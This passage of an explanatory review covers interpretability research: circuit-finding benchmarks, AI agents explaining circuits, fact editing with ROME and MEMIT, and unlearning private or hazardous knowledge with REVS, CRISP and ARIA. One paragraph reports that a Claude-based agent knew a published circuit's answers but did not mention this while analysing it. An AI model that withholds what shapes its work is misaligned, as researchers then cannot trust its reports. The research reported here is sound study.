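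The theory explains the model's mistakes less well. Sums that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, and these neurons supported the correct answer only slightly less. People also recognised and named the patterns in the activations, so the model's own categories may differ. All four models read a number such as 226 as a single token, but a model that reads each digit separately might learn to add in columns, as children do.

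It is also debatable whether the bag of heuristics is "without algorithms", because many overlapping patterns that together single out one number could count as an unusual algorithm. A safer conclusion is that these models do not appear to add column by column and carry the one. A benchmark the group helped build has since tested this directly.

### Comparing the methods

Interpretability researchers have often tested new methods on tasks and measures of their own choosing, which makes it hard to tell whether the field is progressing. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) proposed a common standard, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Seven of the paper's 23 authors were at the Technion. The acknowledgements list a Google academic gift to Belinkov and an Apple PhD fellowship for Orgad.

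MIB has two tracks. The first compares methods for finding circuits, on four tasks: working out who receives something in a sentence, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions. It scores a circuit C taken from a full model N by its faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here *m* is the gap between the scores of the right answer and of the answer to the second prompt, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A circuit that does nothing scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. Since a larger circuit can match the model more easily, MIB measures *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and combines the results in two ways:

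CPR = ∫ f dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

where *k* is the share of connections in the circuit. CPR rewards methods that find components which help with the task, so higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuit departs from the full model, including the components that make it perform worse, so 0 is best.

The best method overall was EAP-IG-inputs. Patching every connection separately is too slow in a large model, so this method estimates the effects from gradients, which show how the output would respond to small changes in each activation. On Llama 3.1 8B, its CMD was 0.01 or less for sentences and arithmetic, but 0.22 for the harder science questions. Random circuits scored about 0.75. Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced the method in 2024, and two of them also co-wrote MIB. MIB's public leaderboards and hidden test data at least allow others to challenge the result.

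A faithful circuit may still not be the right one. Mueller and colleagues also used a small model they had trained to contain a known circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5, EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71 at picking out the right connections. A similar method that takes longer to run scored 0.81.

MIB's second track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular concept, such as carrying the one in addition. For example, "17 + 25 =" requires a carry and "30 + 47 =" does not. If a method has found where the model stores the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1 8B, no method got the expected result in more than 65% of cases, and in Gemma 2 2B the results were no better than chance. This fits the bag of heuristics, although the carry might exist in a form that these methods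 cannot detect.

Other concepts were easier to find. The table gives the success rate, averaged over layers, for the position of the correct option in a simple multiple-choice question.

| Units that researchers changed | Gemma 2 2B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for this concept (DAS) | 77 | 77 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 66 |
| Selected SAE features | 51 | 58 |
| All activations at one position | 44 | 46 |

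Distributed alignment search (DAS) had an advantage because it learns its directions from examples of the concept, while an SAE learns its features without a target concept. It is more surprising that SAE features did no better than plain neurons, since researchers train SAEs to get features that are easier to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for circuits, where neurons give as sparse an account as SAE features.

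*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that other researchers improved on these scores in a competition based on MIB. They found better circuits by combining several methods and by dropping components with unstable effects. Non-linear methods did substantially better at finding concepts. But flexible methods, like powerful probes, may learn the concept themselves instead of finding it in the model.

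### Can AI agents explain circuits?

Once researchers have found a circuit, they still have to work out what each part does, which is slow. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to do this. They gave it six circuits from earlier papers, with between 8 and 64 components each. For each component, the agent suggested hypotheses, chose experiments such as activation patching, and revised its ideas. As a baseline, they gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results and had it explain each component in one step.

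Another model, GPT-5, judged whether the explanations matched those of the human experts. The agent often agreed with the experts, though not consistently. It did no better overall than the one-shot baseline, even though it could design experiments.

The comparison was unreliable for two reasons. First, published explanations can be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in a small model, Pythia-160M, a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

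The second problem is that the agent may already know the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the best-known circuit, which completes sentences like the one about Anna and David, it listed the heads and their roles without running any experiment. It had not mentioned this knowledge while analysing the circuit, and its explanations were imperfect, so the problem would have been easy to miss. They then mixed random noise into the experimental results. Performance held up at moderate noise levels but dropped sharply above 70%, so the agent was using the evidence at least in part.

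Belinkov's group proposed a way to test groupings of attention heads without expert explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. The test checks whether heads in the same group are more interchangeable than heads from different groups. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a better grouping.

| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent (average) | One-shot (average) |
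|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups score clearly higher than random ones, so the test measures something real, but even the experts' groups score low. Either heads with the same label often do somewhat different things, or swapping weights is a crude way to compare them, for instance because heads in different layers receive different inputs. The test also doesn't measure whether the description of a group is correct.

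In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by using 84 small models that implement known programs. The correct explanation of each model is known for certain, and no agent could have read about these models' circuits in well-known papers. They left out the names task because of the memorisation Haklay and colleagues had reported.

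The best agent assigned 79% of components to the correct one of five categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. Another agent correctly described the whole model's task in 83% of cases. Agents did worse at describing single components in detail, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually based their first hypotheses on the evidence but tended to fail later, when testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded.

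These circuits have fewer than two components on average, so they are much easier than the ones Haklay and colleagues used. Khan and colleagues also tried a harder case, a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of its 10 components. But other researchers had already published that circuit, so some of the agent's explanations may have come from the published work.

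## Can a model be corrected by editing the parts that were found?

Belinkov considers fixing a model's faults efficiently to be one of the main uses of interpretability. His group has tried to rewrite single facts, remove private or dangerous information, and steer a model towards a chosen subject while it runs. Each of these works to some extent, but it is less clear how much of the success comes from understanding the model, especially for ROME, the best-known method.

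### Where does a model recall a fact?

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Belinkov was one of the four authors, with Kevin Meng, David Bau and Alex Andonian. They began by asking where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Their search method, causal tracing, is a form of causal mediation analysis with three runs:

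1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer.

The total and indirect effects are here differences in P, the probability of the right answer:

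- Total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)
- Indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. This was surprising because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at "Needle" it has not yet reached the words that show the prompt is about a location.

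Restoring the MLP layers' outputs at this position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When Meng and colleagues froze the MLPs there in their corrupted state, restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer helped. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject, and that attention heads in later layers carry the relevant ones to the end of the sentence.

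### How ROME rewrites a fact

An MLP contains two tables of weights. The first turns the incoming numbers into a pattern of neuron activity, and the second, W, turns that pattern into the MLP's output. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory of keys and values. A key *k* is the pattern of activity for a subject, a value *v* is an output that carries facts about the subject, and Wk ≈ v. To change a fact, ROME inserts a new pair (k*, v*) while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible:

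Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C summarises which keys are common, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, so the output barely changes for a subject whose key has little in common with k*. The update is "rank-one" because it is the product of one column of numbers and one row.

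Suppose researchers want the model to say that Pierre Curie, a physicist, worked in medicine. They feed it short random texts that end in "Pierre Curie" and average the neuron activity at the last token to get k*. Then they search for an output v* that makes the model complete "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine", while hardly changing how it continues "Pierre Curie is a". Finally, they use the formula to write the pair k* and v* into the MLP of one middle layer.

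After this edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister. Given a different opening, it credited Curie with the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, a mistake it had also made before the edit. So the edit carried over to new wordings and did not change what the model wrote about a similar person, but the model also generated false details about Curie's career to match the false fact.

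Meng and colleagues tested model editing on 7,500 false facts. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. MEND, a rival method, uses a second network to predict the changes to the weights.

| Method | Edit succeeds (%) | Succeeds when reworded (%) | Similar subjects keep the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
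| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with small changes only | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method to do well in all three columns. Fifteen volunteers found its text more consistent with the new fact than text from the more cautious fine-tuning, but less fluent. Its edits also work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change what it says about Seattle's landmarks.

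Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. The method extends ROME to thousands of facts and spreads the changes over several layers. It rewrote 10,000 facts at once with 96.7% success, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied one fact at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that a long series of edits with either method increasingly damages other facts, and that ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT.

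### Did finding the fact help to edit it?

ROME looks like a clear case where understanding a model made it possible to control it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for individual facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layers where the tracing effect is largest. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and edited each fact at nine layers.

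The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. The two together explained 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing. Editing the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit still changed many facts that seemed to be stored in other layers.

One reason for caution is that ROME achieved over 96% of the largest possible change at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, other measures of success, another model, and other goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

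This refutes the idea that researchers should trace a fact to decide which layer to edit. It also undermines the ROME paper's argument that successful edits confirm that the middle MLPs store facts, because if an edit works almost anywhere, its success is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

Averaged over many facts, tracing did point to the MLPs and to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better at that token than at others, so the results do not show that ROME fails or that tracing is worthless. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture, that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact.

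These findings partly support Control-LM's premise that control requires understanding. Knowing roughly how models recall facts helped with editing, but knowing where a model recalls one particular fact did not.

### Do edits carry over to related facts?

If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league and country of residence also change. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 5,000 edits to test whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts it implies. The three popular editing methods they tried on five models changed the chosen fact but often failed to change the implied ones, though results were better on larger models.

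The best method in Cohen and colleagues' study was to state the new fact in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged, but even then the models made many mistakes. Researchers are still working on the problem, as *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) shows. For keeping a model up to date, a prompt seems easier and more reliable than an edit to the weights. The case for changing weights is stronger when the aim is to remove information, since a prompt leaves it in the model.

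### Removing private information with REVS

Language models sometimes memorise personal details from their training text and repeat them. Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, developed a way to make a model stop producing a particular email address or number. Since anyone who wants the address needs all of it, REVS targets only its two rarest tokens. For each of these tokens, it works through the model as follows:

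1. Find the layers whose output ranks the token high among possible next tokens.
2. In each of these layers, take the MLP neurons that are most active when the model reads the prompt, and pick those most strongly associated with the token.
3. Convert the neuron's output weights *n* into token scores with the model's vocabulary table, v = W_U · n.
4. Lower the sensitive token's score and leave the other scores alone.
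5. Convert the scores back into weights, n* = W_U⁺ · v, where W_U⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square table has.

A neuron has far fewer weights than the vocabulary has tokens, so it can match the altered scores only approximately. REVS therefore keeps lowering the score until the token ranks low enough, then moves on to the next neuron if necessary.

Ashuach and colleagues found 205 email addresses and 203 web addresses that Llama 3 8B had already memorised. They also generated 200 sentences with invented social security numbers and trained the model to memorise them. The table compares REVS with constrained fine-tuning, the best of six rival methods. A forgetting score of 100 means at least one of the two target tokens has dropped out of the model's 100 most likely tokens. The "others kept" columns give the share of other memorised items of the same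 kind that the model could still reproduce.

| Information | REVS: forgetting | REVS: others kept (%) | Fine-tuning: forgetting | Fine-tuning: others kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 98.9 | 82.2 | 63.9 | 24.3 |
| Email addresses | 59.7 | 65.7 | 53.0 | 49.3 |
| Web addresses | 78.2 | 30.9 | 59.1 | 18.6 |

REVS did much better on the artificial social security numbers than on the details the model had picked up in ordinary training, which are the realistic case. Some rival methods, including a version of MEMIT, erased the targeted email addresses more thoroughly but also erased most of the other addresses. REVS hardly changed the model's general knowledge, but removing the social security numbers lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 47.8% to 44.2%, perhaps because both involve digits.

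Ashuach and colleagues also measured how well the deletions withstood attempts to recover the information. REVS resisted these attempts best on every dataset and in both models, except for email addresses in Llama, where it was a close second. They say they have not yet tested it against finer-grained attempts or on larger amounts of data.

REVS supports the group's approach better than ROME does in one respect, because its results depended on which parts of the model the researchers changed. Choosing neurons by both their activity and their association with the token worked better than choosing them at random or by either criterion alone.

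### Suppressing a dangerous subject with CRISP

REVS removes exact strings of text, but knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous has no fixed wording. To remove such knowledge, *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It runs a model on two sets of texts, for example abstracts on expert-level virology and abstracts on general biology. It selects features that are active on many more tokens in the first set than in the second, then keeps only those whose total activation is also much higher in the first set.

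It then fine-tunes the model to stop activating these features. The training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

L = α · L_unlearn + β · L_retain + γ · L_coherence

The first penalty grows as the chosen features activate more strongly on the dangerous texts. The second grows as the model's activations on the harmless texts move away from their original values. The third does the same for a few ordinary sentences on related topics, to keep the model's writing fluent.

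Ashuach and colleagues tested CRISP on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Random guessing scores about 25%. The table gives results before and after CRISP. A language model rated the fluency of text about the subject from 0 to 2.

| Model and subject | Hazardous questions (%) | Related harmless questions (%) | General knowledge (%) | Fluency |
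|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biology | 68.3 → 30.9 | 76.8 → 74.1 | 61.2 → 60.3 | 1.24 → 0.77 |
| Gemma, biology | 55.3 → 29.7 | 55.3 → 54.5 | 46.3 → 46.3 | 1.07 → 0.92 |
| Llama, cybersecurity | 41.0 → 29.4 | 54.0 → 53.0 | 61.2 → 58.9 | 1.27 → 1.14 |
| Gemma, cybersecurity | 33.9 → 27.3 | 39.0 → 38.0 | 46.3 → 46.3 | 1.05 → 0.81 |

CRISP's main drawback is that it reduces fluency, by more than a third for Llama on biology. Two rival methods, RMU and ELM, did more damage in most cases. For Llama on biology, for example, RMU left accuracy at 34.5% on the hazardous questions and cut it to 67.8% on the harmless ones. Both rivals push whole activations away from their original values, whereas CRISP suppresses selected features. These results are fairly good evidence that interpretability can improve on ordinary fine-tuning, because CRISP is itself a form of fine-tuning and differs mainly in what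 it targets.

The features did not always match their labels. An automatic tool had labelled one feature that CRISP selected in Gemma as being about flowers, but inspection showed that it also responded to text about viruses replicating.

A model that scores near chance may still contain the knowledge that editing was meant to remove. Ashuach and colleagues admit that CRISP cannot guarantee complete removal, that traces may remain spread through the model, and that whether it resists deliberate attempts to recover the knowledge is an open question. They did not measure that resistance, although the REVS study had.

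### Blocking knowledge without removing it

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, September 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged instead of trying to remove anything from them. It trains a small linear classifier on SAE features to detect when the model is starting on a forbidden topic. If the classifier's score passes a threshold, the model answers "I don't know". Otherwise it responds as normal.

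The advantage of this method, called ARIA, is that its failures are easy to trace. The model reveals forbidden knowledge only when the detector misses it, and harmless answers get worse only when the detector flags them by mistake. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, ARIA reduced accuracy more than four methods that alter weights did, while general knowledge stayed within 1% of the original. In three tests of whether the forgotten knowledge could be recovered, ARIA's forgetting changed by less than 1%.

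These results do not show that ARIA is better than CRISP, because Li and colleagues did not include CRISP in their comparison and used smaller models, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. ARIA could work for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but anyone with the weights can run the model without the detector, which is why Ashuach and colleagues wanted to change the weights themselves. However, Li and colleagues point to growing evidence that knowledge apparently removed from weights often comes back, so CRISP's changes may not last.

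### Is steering with SAE features any good?

Steering means changing a model's activations as it writes, to push the text towards a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It is also where interpretability methods have faced their toughest comparison with simpler ones. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on lists of 500 concepts with Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

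Averaged over both models, prompting scored 0.894, LoRA (a lightweight form of fine-tuning) 0.615, and SAE features 0.165. Linear probes scored only 0.098, although they were among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept. A direction that works well for detecting a concept in the activations evidently does not always work well for producing it.

Belinkov's group replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), which drew a similar distinction between features that respond to certain words in the input and features that make the model write certain words. One feature in Gemma was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it did nothing useful, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". Amplifying a feature for "hair" produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

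To find features of the second kind, they amplify each feature while the model processes the neutral phrase "In my experience," and check whether the words linked to that feature become more likely. Most features scored high on one role or the other, and few on both. The table shows the results on AxBench with Gemma 2 9B when they kept only features that passed this test.

| Method | Concepts from layer 20 | Concepts from layer 31 |
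|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, the group's own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features that passed the test | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to AxBench's published scores. Relative to their own run without the filter, the improvement is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The filter also drops any concept whose feature fails the test, so the last row covers only some of the concepts, while the prompting and LoRA scores cover all of them. The group has shown that AxBench underrated SAEs, but prompting still scores about twice as high.

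Wu and colleagues themselves blamed part of the poor result on the automatic labels used to describe SAE features, and later work supports them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to LoRA's score by using labelled examples to choose and label features. This gives up some of the appeal of SAEs, which normally need no such examples. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the usual practice of choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour does not find the best ones for steering.
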